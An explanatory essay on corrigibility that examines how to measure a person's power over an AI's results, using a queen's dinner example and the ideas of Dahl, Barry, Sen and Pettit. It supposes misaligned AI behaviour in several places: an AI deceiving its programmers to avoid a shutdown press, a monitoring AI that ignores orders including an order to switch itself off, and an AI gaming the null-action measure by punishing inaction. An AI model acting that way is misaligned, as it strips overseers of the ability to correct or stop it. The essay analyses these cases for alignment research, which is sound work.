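# Measuring a person's power over an AI's results, and why comparison with doing nothing fails

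## How a person's values, actions and results are modelled

In AI research, corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to keep the person it serves, called the principal, able to correct it, redirect it and shut it down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the dangers of very capable AI, proposed the goal in 2014. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* glosses the word as "able to be corrected" and describes the hope for AIs that help their programmers rather than hinder them, even as the AIs grow smarter and while their goals still contain mistakes. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, later put power at the centre of the idea. On his account, a corrigible AI works to keep its principal powerful, so describing precisely what such an AI would do requires a way to tell how much power a person has over what the AI brings about.

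### Why corrigibility came to depend on power

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave corrigibility its first formal treatment in *Corrigibility* and listed four requirements. A corrigible AI must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

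Most goals give an AI a reason to stop its programmers from changing them. An AI that maximises some measure of success U judges every possible future by U, and a future in which its programmers have replaced U with something better usually scores badly. The AI has this reason even if it knows that the programmers meant to give it a different goal. Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for deception don't help much, because the AI still has a motive to deceive and is rewarded for finding a form of deception that the penalties don't cover.

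The same paper works through a small version with a shutdown button. The argument uses expected value, which the measures of power also need. Expected value is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an AI scores 100 for carrying on with its work and 40 for shutting down when someone presses the button, and that the chance of a press is 50%. Its expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. If deceiving the programmers lowers its score for working to 95 but cuts the chance of a press to 10%, its expected value becomes 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5, so the AI does better by deceiving them. If the reward for shutting down is large enough, the AI instead gains by provoking people into pressing the button.

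Setting the two rewards equal removes both temptations in this small case, because the AI's reward no longer depends on whether anyone presses the button. Harms considers that indifference too weak. An indifferent AI has no reason to mend a broken button or to tell its principal something she needs to know before deciding, and it may still manipulate her to further its other work. He wants an AI that actively seeks to have its principal in control.

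Harms (2024), in *0. CAST* ("corrigibility as singular target"), the opening essay of a series, therefore proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. He considers corrigibility a single, fairly simple property that gives rise to obedience, caution, transparency and willingness to shut down. It has to be the only goal because a second one, even a well-meant one such as ethical behaviour, would give the AI something to protect from correction. His working definition is that a corrigible AI robustly acts to empower its principal to freely fix flaws in the AI's structure, thoughts and actions, along with the consequences of those actions. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, restated the proposal for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, and made empowering the principal the model's overriding objective.

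Two training examples from Potham and Harms illustrate this. In one, the principal tells the AI to draw cats, and it does. Cat pictures have no obvious bearing on her ability to correct anything, but her spoken commands are part of that ability, so ignoring even one would reduce it. In the other, she tells the AI to throw out all the food in the pantry, and the AI donates the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. Potham and Harms mark this as a failure. The result may well be better than the one she ordered, but the AI reached it by pursuing something other than her power.

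Some definitions of corrigibility do not depend on power in this way. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, counts a goal as corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels. One condition in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is that agents do not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. Both conditions are closer to pass-or-fail tests. An AI with Harms's goal needs a quantity to compare, because it has to choose between courses of action that leave its principal with more or less power.

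The quantity also does not measure whether the principal's goals are good. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes corrigible agents, which defer to legitimate principals, from submissive ones, which follow any instruction, including malicious ones. It describes designing agents that are corrigible but not submissive as an unsolved problem. Harms's corrigible AI does not fit neatly into either category. If its own principal ordered it to build a bioweapon, it would check repeatedly that she understood the consequences and then comply. *0. CAST* therefore lists misuse among the main dangers of the proposal, and Harms's answer is to be very careful about who the principal is.

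### Four nodes and six arrows

Harms's attempt to measure power, which he withdrew in 2025, starts from a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain fact, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. The first node is called a parent of the second. "Upstream" means anywhere further back along the arrows.

Harms calls the person Alice. A full diagram of her situation would have many nodes. Her genes influence what she wants, as would brainwashing. What she wants influences what she deliberately does, and it also shows in her body language, which she does not control. Her beliefs influence what she does too. The parts of the world that her behaviour might affect, such as what she eats or whether Bob likes her, are downstream of all this. Harms merges everything upstream of her values into a single node, picks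 one part of the world to study, and averages out the rest, which leaves four nodes.

| Node | Contents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Everything upstream of Alice's values, including the AI and its policy | None |
| Values | A function that gives each possible result a number for how good Alice finds it | Environment |
| Actions | What Alice deliberately does, including nothing | Environment, Values |
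| Domain | The part of the world in question, such as her diet | Environment, Values, Actions |

The AI is placed upstream of Alice, even though its whole job is to respond to her, because its policy is already in place before she orders. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the AI might meet. For example, the policy "serve whatever she orders" stays the same whether Alice asks for cake or for broccoli, although the food differs.

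Five of the six arrows are unsurprising. The sixth runs directly from Values to Domain, bypassing Actions. In the full diagram, this was a longer path in which Alice's wishes show in her face or posture, somebody notices, and the world changes accordingly. Once Harms averages out the body language, Alice's values influence what happens directly, independently of anything she chose to do. For most of history this influence has been weak because it depended on attentive people noticing what someone wanted. A sufficiently perceptive AI could make it the strongest arrow in the graph. The most important example in the argument will be an AI that reads Alice's values directly and fulfils them once she does anything, whatever she does.

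In symbols, lower-case letters stand for particular settings of the nodes: x for an environment, v for a set of values, a for an action and d for a result. P(a | x, v) is the probability that Alice takes action a in environment x with values v, and P(d | x, v, a) is the probability of result d once all three parents have their settings. The arrows amount to the statement that, within one environment,

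P(v, a, d | x) = P(v | x) × P(a | x, v) × P(d | x, v, a).

The v in the last factor represents the arrow from Values directly to Domain. The factor simplifies to P(d | x, a) if the people and machines around Alice respond only to her orders, and to P(d | x, v) if they respond only to her wishes.

Harms also assumes that every possible set of values has at least a tiny probability, however strongly genes or brainwashing push Alice towards certain values. Whatever her values, every possible action has at least a tiny probability too, including the null action (doing nothing). These assumptions make hypothetical questions answerable. A probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined, so if Alice could not possibly like broccoli, nobody could use the network to work out what would happen if she did.

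The model leaves out time. Because Values are upstream of Actions, nothing the AI does after Alice has acted can change what she wants. This is false of real people over all but very short periods. Harms treats the single-step version as an initial simplification.

### Queen Alice's dinner

In Harms's worked example, Alice is a queen with many servants, and the Domain is her diet. She rates the three possible dinners on a scale from −100 to 100, with pizza at +80, cake at +10 and broccoli at −50.

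Alice can be compared with hypothetical versions of herself who want other things only if they all rate results on the same bounded scale. Otherwise, whichever version used the biggest numbers would dominate every average. Harms does not stretch Alice's ratings so that her favourite dinner gets +100 and her least favourite gets −100. That would imply that dinner is all she cares about, whereas most people leave room on the scale for things worse than broccoli and better than pizza.

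Alice orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the other two 5% of the time, through slips of the tongue or passing whims. (Those figures already add up to 100%, so the tiny chance that she orders nothing at all has vanished in the rounding.) If her servants bring exactly what she orders, the expected value of her dinner is

0.90 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 70.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different. Suppose that Alice had liked broccoli best, while the palace and its servants stayed the same. She would then have ordered broccoli 90% of the time and each of the other two dishes 5% of the time. The value of these dinners depends on whose ratings are used. By the ratings of the real Alice, who dislikes broccoli, they are worth 0.90 × (−50) + 0.05 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 = −40.5 on average. The Alice who likes broccoli best would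 rate the same dinners highly. Much of the later disagreement between measures is about which facts to vary and which ratings to keep.

Harms calls a measurement local when it concerns one environment and one set of values, here this palace and the ratings +80, +10 and −50. A local measurement can still consider hypothetical values, as in the broccoli case, but it must hold the environment fixed. Harms requires this because Alice could otherwise seem to have influence she lacks. Suppose an AI in the palace kitchen draws a random number and uses it to decide both which food to serve and which food to make Alice crave. Someone who averaged over all the possible draws would find that Alice gets cake when she loves cake and broccoli when she loves broccoli, and might conclude that her wishes determine what is served. In fact, the draw determines both. If it is held fixed at cake, Alice would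 get cake even if she wanted broccoli.

### Power in words

Harms's intuitive definition is that a person has power over some part of the world to the extent that her values shape it through her actions. She wants something and acts on that desire, and her action moves the world towards what she wants. In the graph, this is the path from Values through Actions to Domain.

Alice's values influence her orders, and her orders influence what she is served. Either link can fail. The first fails if somebody forces her to say "pizza" whatever she would like to eat. The kitchen may then obey her exactly, but her orders no longer depend on her values. The second fails if the servants ignore her orders. In either case, she might still get the pizza she wants by luck, or because the cook happens to like it, so a satisfying dinner is weak evidence that both links hold.

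Power in this sense is a matter of degree, and Alice can have more of it in some parts of her life than in others. She can also have power over something she doesn't care about, such as the colour of the dining room, if a version of her who did care could have the room repainted by asking. Harms allows that someone can gain power and then use it badly or not at all.

None of this yet measures Alice's power. Her dinner has an expected value of 70 when the servants obey her, but that measures how well she eats, and she might eat that well in a palace where nobody listened to her. To find her contribution, we have to compare the 70 with the expected value of the dinner she would have had if she had acted differently or not at all.

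## Power as the gain over doing nothing

The easiest comparison to make is with a dinner at which Alice says nothing. Take the expected value of what she eats when she acts as she usually does, subtract the expected value of what she eats when she does nothing, and the remainder is what her acting adds. Harms once thought of power this way, and had given the idea up by the time he published his own measure in 2024. He describes it only in words. In the symbols of the four-node model it is

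null-action difference(x, v) = E[v(d), with a from P(A | x, v)] − E[v(d), with a = a₀],

where a₀ is the null action and d comes from P(D | x, v, a) in both terms. The palace and Alice's values are the same on both sides of the minus sign. Only what she does changes.

In the dinner example, suppose the kitchen sends up each of the three dishes a third of the time when Alice is silent. Silence is then worth (80 + 10 − 50) / 3 = 13.3. Perfectly obedient servants give her 70 when she acts as usual, so they score 70 − 13.3 = 56.7. Careless servants, who bring the dish she named 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, give her 44.5 and score 31.2. Harms calculated the 44.5 but gave no figures for silence, so all the differences here are new calculations from his ratings.

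### What speaks for it

The measure correctly excludes luck. If the cook makes pizza every night whatever anyone says, Alice eats very well, but she would eat equally well if she said nothing, so the difference is 80 − 80 = 0. We can also compute the measure from just Alice's actual ratings, her habits and how the household reacts to her, without imagining versions of Alice who prefer broccoli or deciding how likely each one is.

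Political scientists have used a subtraction of this kind since the 1950s. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl treated power as a relation between people: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. His formula takes the probability that B does x if A performs some act and subtracts the probability that B does x if A does not. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964) restates this formula. With obedient servants, Alice's order raises the probability of pizza from 1/3 to 1, so her power over the kitchen with respect to pizza is 2/3. Dahl suggested ranking United States senators by their power over foreign policy or tax legislation. The null-action difference replaces his two probabilities with two expected values, which weight each result by how much Alice cares about it.

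Everyday judgements about causes often follow the same pattern. Under the "but-for" test, an event caused a result if the result would not have happened without it. The most widely accepted philosophical account of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, applies that test to how well a person's life goes. An action harms her if she would have been better off without it.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action. Harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default, counted as zero if she would have been no better off, and averaged over the ways things might have gone. Benefit is the same quantity with the two sides swapped. Their first theorem connects these to expected value:

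E[value of the action] − E[value of the default action] = expected benefit − expected harm.

In one of their examples, a disease kills half of its untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, both treatments gain 0.3 over no treatment. Yet treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived without it.

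The left-hand side of the theorem has the same form as the null-action difference. In Richens and colleagues' setting, an agent such as a doctor acts on somebody else. If Alice fills both roles and silence is the default, then by the theorem her 56.7 equals an expected benefit of 61 minus an expected harm of 4.3. This assumes that her order reveals nothing about what the kitchen would have sent unasked. The harm comes from her slips of the tongue and passing whims, which sometimes bring her a worse dinner than silence would have.

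A default also helps separate what an agent contributed from what would have happened anyway. Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant managing a volatile investment. It can multiply the investment up to twentyfold, make a clever trade that adds $10 to the return with certainty, or cancel the investment. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the trade, because the trade doesn't reduce the variance. It would rather shrink or cancel the investment, as if it had caused the market's losses itself. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces the expected return.

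Engineers use the same subtraction to train teams of AI agents that share a single reward. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) explains that a "difference reward" measures each agent's contribution by taking the team's reward and subtracting the reward the team would have received if that agent had taken a default action. Comparison with inaction is common in AI safety too. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) lists several methods that penalise an AI for changing the world relative to a baseline, often one in which it did nothing. The inaction in those baselines is the AI's own (its null policy), whereas a₀ is Alice's inaction.

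### An AI that ignores what she orders

Harms's counterexample is the AI that reads Alice's wishes from her body language and fulfils them as soon as she does anything at all. Put this monitoring AI in charge of the kitchen. If Alice orders pizza, she gets pizza. If she orders broccoli by a slip of the tongue, she gets pizza, and if she orders the AI to switch itself off, she gets pizza then too. When she does nothing, the kitchen chooses among the three dishes at random as before. The AI's score is therefore

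80 − 13.3 = 66.7,

against 56.7 for the obedient servants. The extra 10 points come from the slips and whims, which the servants carry out and the AI overrides. On this measure Alice has more power in the palace where nobody follows her orders.

Harms rejected the measure on these grounds. He allows that Alice might be content, since she gets what she wants, but her choice of action no longer matters, and power as he defines it works through actions. One could reply that getting what she wants is itself a kind of power, but that would mean giving up his definition. The mistake is especially serious for corrigibility, because the orders the AI ignores include those Alice would use to correct it.

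The counterexample depends on the AI waiting until she does something. If it also served pizza when she was silent, the difference would be 80 − 80 = 0, which is correct because her actions would contribute nothing. Now suppose that when she is silent, the AI serves pizza with probability q and otherwise leaves the kitchen to choose at random. It ignores her orders at every value of q, but its score is 66.7 × (1 − q), which falls below the obedient servants' 56.7 only when q exceeds 15%.

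The score therefore depends on what happens when Alice does nothing, which is rare. Someone watching ordinary dinners at the palace could not distinguish a monitoring AI that scores 66.7 from one that scores 0. An AI with this measure as its goal would also have a reason to withhold help, because it would score 0 for looking after Alice before she acted and 66.7 for keeping the pizza from her until she did.

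The measure can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the servants obey every order, and send up pizza, which they know she likes, whenever she says nothing. Acting as usual is worth 70 and silence is worth 80, so her score is −10, even though the servants do exactly what she tells them.

This resembles a problem with the but-for test called preemption. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the but-for test the heart attack did not cause his death. They avoid this verdict by holding fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Given that fact, Batman would have lived without the heart attack. Alice's order for pizza similarly preempts pizza that was coming anyway.

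Fixing the preemption problem would not fix the measure's score for the monitoring AI, because the null-action difference compares acting with not acting, never one action with another. For the monitoring AI, P(d | x, v, a) is the same for every action except a₀, and that exception produces the whole score. Beckers and colleagues state causes as contrasts, "this rather than that". In those terms, ordering pizza rather than staying silent affects what the monitoring AI serves, but ordering pizza rather than cake does not. Someone who wants to correct an AI needs the choice between actions to affect the result, because a correction only works if "stop" leads to something different from "carry on".

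### Making silence worse

An AI can also raise the score without doing anything for Alice when she acts. Take the obedient kitchen and change one rule, so that it serves broccoli whenever she is silent. The score becomes

70 − (−50) = 120,

more than double what it was. Every order brings the same dinner as before. The only change is that saying nothing, which used to be fairly safe, now guarantees her least favourite food. A shopkeeper who pays protection money is likewise much better off paying than not paying, and nobody would call him powerful for it.

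Together, the two faults let an AI get the highest score possible with these three dishes while ignoring Alice's orders and punishing her for silence. It scores 80 + 50 = 130 by giving her pizza after any action and broccoli after silence.

Difference rewards do not have this weakness, because the reward that Foerster and colleagues subtract does not depend on the action the agent is learning to choose. The agent can therefore improve its score only by improving the team's reward. But in the palace, the AI's policy determines what happens after silence as well as after orders, so the AI controls both terms of the subtraction.

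### Whether a different default would help

Doing nothing is often a strange baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing is not always safe for an AI. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle if it does nothing. An appendix to *Counterfactual harm* says that no single default suits every question. People usually judge whether a drug is harmful by imagining the patient without it, but they judge a doctor's neglect by imagining the treatment that the guidelines required.

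Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can hide harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines in prescribing a drug, and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm by definition. Richens and colleagues answer that this question is about the drug, so the right default is no treatment. That answer is reasonable when people judge a past event, because they can choose the comparison to suit their question. It helps less in setting an AI's goal, because the designer must fix the default in advance and the AI then chooses its policy knowing what the default is.

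Five replacements for silence are worth trying on the palace. The table gives the scores of the obedient servants and of the original monitoring AI, and then the highest score that any AI could reach. (As before, the usual mix of orders leaves out the tiny chance that Alice says nothing.)

| Alice's usual actions compared with | Obedient servants | Monitoring AI | Highest possible score, and a policy that reaches it |
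|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 56.7 | 66.7 | 130: pizza after any order, broccoli after silence |
| An order for cake | 60 | 0 | 123.5: broccoli if she orders cake, otherwise pizza |
| An order picked at random | 56.7 | 0 | 73.7: pizza if she orders pizza, otherwise broccoli |
| Her own usual mix of orders | 0 | 0 | 0: any policy |
| Whichever option turns out worst for her | 120 | 66.7 | 130: pizza after any order, broccoli after silence |
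| A fixed value of 13.3 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 66.7: pizza whatever she does |

Using an order for cake as the default exposes the original monitoring AI, which serves pizza whether or not she asks for cake. But the AI's exception can be changed to match the new default. An AI that serves broccoli when she orders cake, and fulfils her wishes after any other order, scores 123.5. The score also depends a good deal on which dish is the default. With pizza as the default, obedient servants would score −10.

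The same problem arises in training teams of agents. Foerster and colleagues note that a suitable default action can be hard to choose, and they replace it with an average over the agent's own possible actions, weighted by how often it takes them. *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2026) instead draws the default from the agent's past actions, partly because a default chosen by hand has to change from task to task. Both methods suit an agent that is learning which of its actions worked. If we measure Alice's orders against her own average, then with obedient servants pizza scores +10, cake −60 and broccoli −120. With the monitoring AI, every order scores 0. The individual scores differ between the two kitchens, but their weighted average is zero in both, because it subtracts Alice's average result from itself.

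Using the worst option as the default removes the need to choose a default. *Counterfactual harm* considers a similar approach, which takes the largest harm over all possible defaults, and finds it undesirable in every example it explores. For instance, treatment 1 would count as harmful because some of the patients who die after it would have survived treatment 2. In the palace, this version at least ranks the obedient servants above the original monitoring AI, but the AI can overtake them by serving broccoli in response to silence.

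Beckers and colleagues propose using a default level of welfare instead of a default action. On their account, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where people expect to tip, but not a waiter in a country without that custom. If the default is a fixed number, the AI has no reason to punish silence, because it can't lower that number. Their definition of harm also includes a separate causal test. Without such a test, the score only measures how well Alice eats, and the cook who makes pizza every night scores as highly as anyone.

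Using a random order as the default comes closest to fixing the measure. *Counterfactual harm* allows random defaults, and this one correctly gives the original monitoring AI a 0, because it compares Alice's usual orders with others she could have given. But it still does not make obedience the best policy. Suppose the kitchen starts serving broccoli whenever Alice asks for cake. She loses 60 points each time, but she asks for cake only 5% of the time, so her usual dinners lose 3 points on average. The random orders include cake a third of the time, so their average falls by 20. Disobeying her order for cake therefore raises the kitchen's score by 17. Someone who loved cake would be badly off in that palace, but every version of the measure uses only the ratings of the actual Alice, who prefers pizza.

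## The view that having one's wishes carried out is power

The null-action difference ranks the monitoring AI above the obedient servants, 66.7 to 56.7. Harms treats this as an error because the AI ignores Alice's orders. But the AI always brings her favourite dinner, because it is her favourite, while the servants follow her orders even when she misspeaks. If power means having one's wishes carried out, Alice has more of it with the AI, so the ranking is right and the counterexample fails. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defended something close to this view, although he wrote about liberty rather than power.

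### Liberty without holding the controls

Sen came to the question through a theorem he published in 1970 about rules that combine everyone's preferences into one ranking of options for society. He proved that no such rule can give a consistent ranking for every set of preferences while also respecting unanimous preferences and letting at least two people each be decisive about something in their own personal sphere. Several critics replied that the theorem rests on a misleading picture of liberty. Sen defended it in "Liberty and Social Choice" (1983), and Sugden, one of the critics, argued in "Liberty, Preference, and Choice" (1985) that the defence does not work.

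Part of the dispute was about the word "decisive", which Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, reads in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, a person is decisive about A and B only if she can choose between them. In the broad sense, she is also decisive if the result depends on what she would have chosen, even if she never gets to choose. In Harms's graph, the path from Values through Actions to Domain counts in both senses, while the direct arrow from Values to Domain counts only in the broad sense.

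Sen preferred the broad reading. He appraised the idea that liberty is control in *Liberty as Control* (1982), and in a 1983 article that Pettit quotes, he concluded, "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate". In one of his examples, doctors withhold a treatment that an unconscious patient would refuse, even though they think this lowers her chances of recovery. She controls nothing at that moment, but Sen holds that the doctors have served her liberty by doing what she would have chosen. In his other example, the police prevent street crime. He does not want to be mugged, so their work serves his liberty, although the police exercise the control.

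The patient is the better example for Alice's case, because the doctors would have treated her if they had cared only about her health. They defer to her wishes even though they think treatment would be better for her welfare. A monitoring AI that served Alice pizza against its own nutritional advice would do much the same.

The broad reading also fits how people live. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, cites an argument that it would be implausible to insist that people control whether there is malaria around them when somebody could eradicate it. She also quotes Sen's remark that a system can rarely, if ever, give each person all the levers of control over her own life. If only the control we exercise ourselves counted, much of what doctors and police do in accordance with our wishes would add nothing to our freedom.

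The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Sen often finds freedom where people merely happen to get what they want. Cohen pointed out that someone who uses her freedom successfully may value two things about it: that events turn out as she wants, and that she herself made them turn out that way. He conceded that the second sometimes matters little. Pettit answers Cohen by adding the condition that a person's preference is decisive only if it is satisfied because it is hers, so that if she had preferred something else, she would have got that instead.

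Without this condition, a prisoner could make himself free by learning to like prison. Sen (1987) makes a similar complaint about economics in *Freedom of Choice*. He describes standard consumer theory as treating a shopper as no worse off when she loses every option except the one she would have bought anyway. Someone who values freedom for its own sake can count the missing options as a loss.

The cook who makes pizza every night fails Pettit's condition, since Alice would still get pizza if she preferred broccoli. The monitoring AI meets the condition because it would have served broccoli if she had preferred it. In Pettit's terms, the AI gives her decisive preference without decisive choice, and this is the strongest reason to doubt Harms's premise.

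Even if having one's wishes carried out is power, the null-action difference still fails to measure it. The AI can raise that score by making the result worse for Alice when she says nothing, without making her preference decide the result any more often. Measuring power in this broad sense requires asking how the result would change if Alice wanted something else, and the null-action difference keeps what she wants fixed.

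### Success, luck and decisiveness

The political philosopher Brian Barry drew a different line in *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980). A person's success is her chance of getting the result she wants if she tries to get it. Her luck is her chance of getting it without trying, and her decisiveness is the difference that trying makes:

success = luck + decisiveness.

With the cook who makes pizza every night, Alice has a success of 1, a luck of 1 and a decisiveness of 0. Someone could be successful all her life in this way and have no power.

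Barry's decisiveness is also a comparison with doing nothing. If "trying" means Alice acting as she usually does, and only her favourite dish counts as success, then her decisiveness is 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57 with the obedient servants and 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 with the monitoring AI. These are the null-action differences divided by 100. Barry's distinction therefore deals with the pizza cook, but if the null-action comparison is mistaken about the AI, Barry's measure repeats the mistake.

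In *Assessing Success and Decisiveness in Voting Situations* (2005), Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano compare one action with another in voting theory. They start with a voting rule and a probability for each possible combination of votes. A voter is successful if the result is the one she voted for. She is decisive if, in addition, voting the other way would have changed the result. Her overall success is the total probability of the combinations in which she is successful, and her overall decisiveness is the total probability of those in which she is decisive.

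Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol choose between X and Y by majority vote, and each votes by tossing a fair coin. There are eight equally likely combinations of votes. Alice is on the winning side in six of them, so her success is 6/8 = 0.75. Her vote decides the result in the four combinations where Bob and Carol disagree, so her decisiveness is 4/8 = 0.5.

Now suppose all three always vote the same way, for X half the time and for Y the other half. Alice always gets the result she votes for, so her success is 1. But if she switched her vote, she would lose two to one, so her decisiveness is 0.

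The probabilities do not tell us why the three always agree. They might all follow the advice of the same newspaper. Or Bob and Carol might be devoted friends of Alice's who can see what she wants and vote for it, whatever she does with her own vote. Her success and decisiveness are the same in both cases, but her wishes matter only in one of them. The table compares these committees with one in which Bob and Carol always disagree. (It assumes that Alice votes for what she wants, and that the newspaper's advice stays the same when we imagine her wanting something else.)

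| Why Bob and Carol vote as they do | Alice's success | Would a different vote from Alice change the result? | Would a different wish change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They follow the newspaper that Alice also follows | 1 | No | No |
| They see what Alice wants and vote for it | 1 | No | Yes |
| They always disagree with each other | 1 | Yes | Yes, through her vote |

Alice's position with the monitoring AI is like her position with the devoted friends. Laruelle and Valenciano's test gives her a decisiveness of 0 there, as Harms would want, but it also gives her 0 with the newspaper readers. "Luck" seems a poor word for what the friends provide, because they would switch their votes to Y if she changed her mind. Sen's view captures that difference, which a measure based only on votes cannot do.

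### Depending on someone else's goodwill

Bob and Carol might fall out with Alice, and then her wishes would count for only one vote in three. Pettit thinks this possibility makes her less free even if it never happens. He accepts that a decisive preference can be enough for freedom, but argues that whether it is decisive must not depend on goodwill that others can withdraw whenever they like.

Pettit's argument is similar to the one about the prisoner. Suppose someone's masters interfere with her constantly because she annoys them. If favour were enough for freedom, she could become free by learning to flatter them or to hide what she is doing. Pettit finds this as implausible as the idea that a prisoner could free himself by coming to like his cell. He also imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to give his poor subjects excellent food, teachers and hospitals, and leaves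 them free to turn any of it down. They live well and will probably continue to, but only while the ruler feels like providing for them.

In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash discusses Pettit's later example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Nora's husband lets her do nearly anything she likes. He forbids only macaroons, which she can hide in her skirts. Pettit still considers her unfree because her husband could restrict her at any time.

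Sen replied with three versions of a disabled woman's life. In one, nobody helps her and she cannot leave her house. In another, volunteers always help her, so she can go out whenever she wants. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Under Pettit's conception of freedom, she is unfree with the volunteers, just as she is with no help. Sen thinks this misses something important, since with the volunteers she can go out.

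Both descriptions seem right, and they answer different questions. Sen is asking what the woman can do today, and Pettit is asking what her ability to do it rests on. Qizilbash points out that Sen's approach can also tell the volunteers from the servants if, for instance, the woman's self-respect requires that she not depend on volunteers. Begon comes down on the side of security. The volunteers may stop coming, and a person who has to court their goodwill does not get the respect due to someone who runs her own life. (In a footnote, she suggests replacing the servants with machines, to set aside any worry about the servants themselves.)

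Pettit's objection applies to obedience as well as to monitoring, because an AI that obeys every order but could stop whenever it liked still leaves Alice dependent on its favour. But he allows that my preference can be decisive even when people act on their own guess about it, provided they would lose their jobs for failing to track it. In one form of this, which he calls "virtual" control, I leave an arrangement alone while it gives me what I want, and would have it changed if it stopped.

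Local measures cannot detect this kind of dependence because they hold the AI's policy fixed. Servants who must obey and servants who happen to feel like obeying give the same probabilities for dinner tonight, so both score 56.7.

### When the monitoring AI gets it wrong

Suppose the AI now reads Alice's wishes correctly 90% of the time, instead of always, and otherwise serves one of the other two dishes, each equally often. Her dinners are then worth 70 on average, the same as with the obedient servants, where the only errors are Alice's own.

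Alice can correct a mistake more easily with the servants than with the AI. Harms's single-step model leaves this out because Alice acts only once in it. Suppose she sends back any dish that is not pizza and orders again, with the same 90% chance of naming the right one. With the servants, she now gets pizza 99% of the time and the average rises to 79. If the AI keeps misreading her face in the same way, a second order changes nothing and the average stays at 70. She might look annoyed, but the AI would have to read that correctly too. On Sen's view, her preference stops being decisive on the evenings when the AI misreads her, while on Harms's view she has no power over dinner even when it reads her correctly.

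Alice's preference remains decisive when she changes her mind, as long as the AI keeps reading her preferences. If she wants pizza at six and broccoli at seven, it serves broccoli at seven. An AI that relied on an old reading would let her past wishes overrule her present ones. The unconscious patient is also bound by her past wishes, but only until she wakes up and can tell the doctors that she has changed her mind, whereas telling the monitoring AI would achieve nothing.

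Harder cases arise when Alice acts against her inclination. Suppose she craves pizza but decides to eat broccoli for her health, and orders it. If her ratings reflect all her reasons, broccoli has the highest rating and the AI should serve it. But the AI learns her wishes from her body language, which may well show the craving more clearly than the decision. If it serves pizza, it fails by Sen's standard as well as Harms's, because Sen compares the result with what she would choose, and she has chosen broccoli. So the defence from Sen applies only to an AI that can tell a considered choice from a craving.

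Alice may also want her orders followed even when they are mistakes. Pettit notes that people have preferences about when their own preferences should prevail, such as a wish to give way in matters that affect others. An AI that respected every wish of this kind would obey Alice whenever she wanted to be obeyed, and the counterexample would mostly fail. Harms's AI, by contrast, serves pizza even when she orders it to switch itself off. But even the more respectful AI would obey her only because it had recognized her wish to be obeyed. If it misread that wish, she could not correct it with an order.

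Finally, suppose the AI becomes unwilling to serve Alice, perhaps after a software update. Sen's view would not have revealed this risk beforehand, because her preference was fully decisive until then. Pettit would say that she lacked freedom all along, unless someone would have replaced the AI once its dinners stopped matching her wishes. If Alice would have to replace it herself, she needs at least one order that works however the AI interprets her wishes. Even an obedient AI might stop obeying, so that order has to work without the AI's cooperation.

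### Words and what to protect

Some of this disagreement is only about words. Sen recalls that the economist Frank Knight thought it a misuse of words to say that a citizen too poor to buy something had lost her freedom, and preferred to say that she lacked power. Sen comments that the choice of word may not matter in substance, so long as the thing itself gets the importance it deserves. Sen and Harms could likewise agree on every fact about the palace, including that Alice's wishes, rather than her orders, determine her dinner. Harms keeps the word "power" for influence that runs through her actions. Anyone who prefers Sen's usage can describe the same facts by saying that the AI gives her indirect power but leaves her without direct power.

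People would still disagree about what an AI should protect even if they all used the same words. If only the match between wishes and results matters, an AI may let Alice's orders lose their effect once it knows her wishes well enough. Sen claimed only that looking solely at who exercises control is inadequate, and Begon quotes him calling active choice an important component of living freely. Begon holds that control matters a great deal in politics, where a government that gives people what it thinks they want can easily become paternalistic. She accepts, though, that benefits people did nothing to obtain can still make their lives better.

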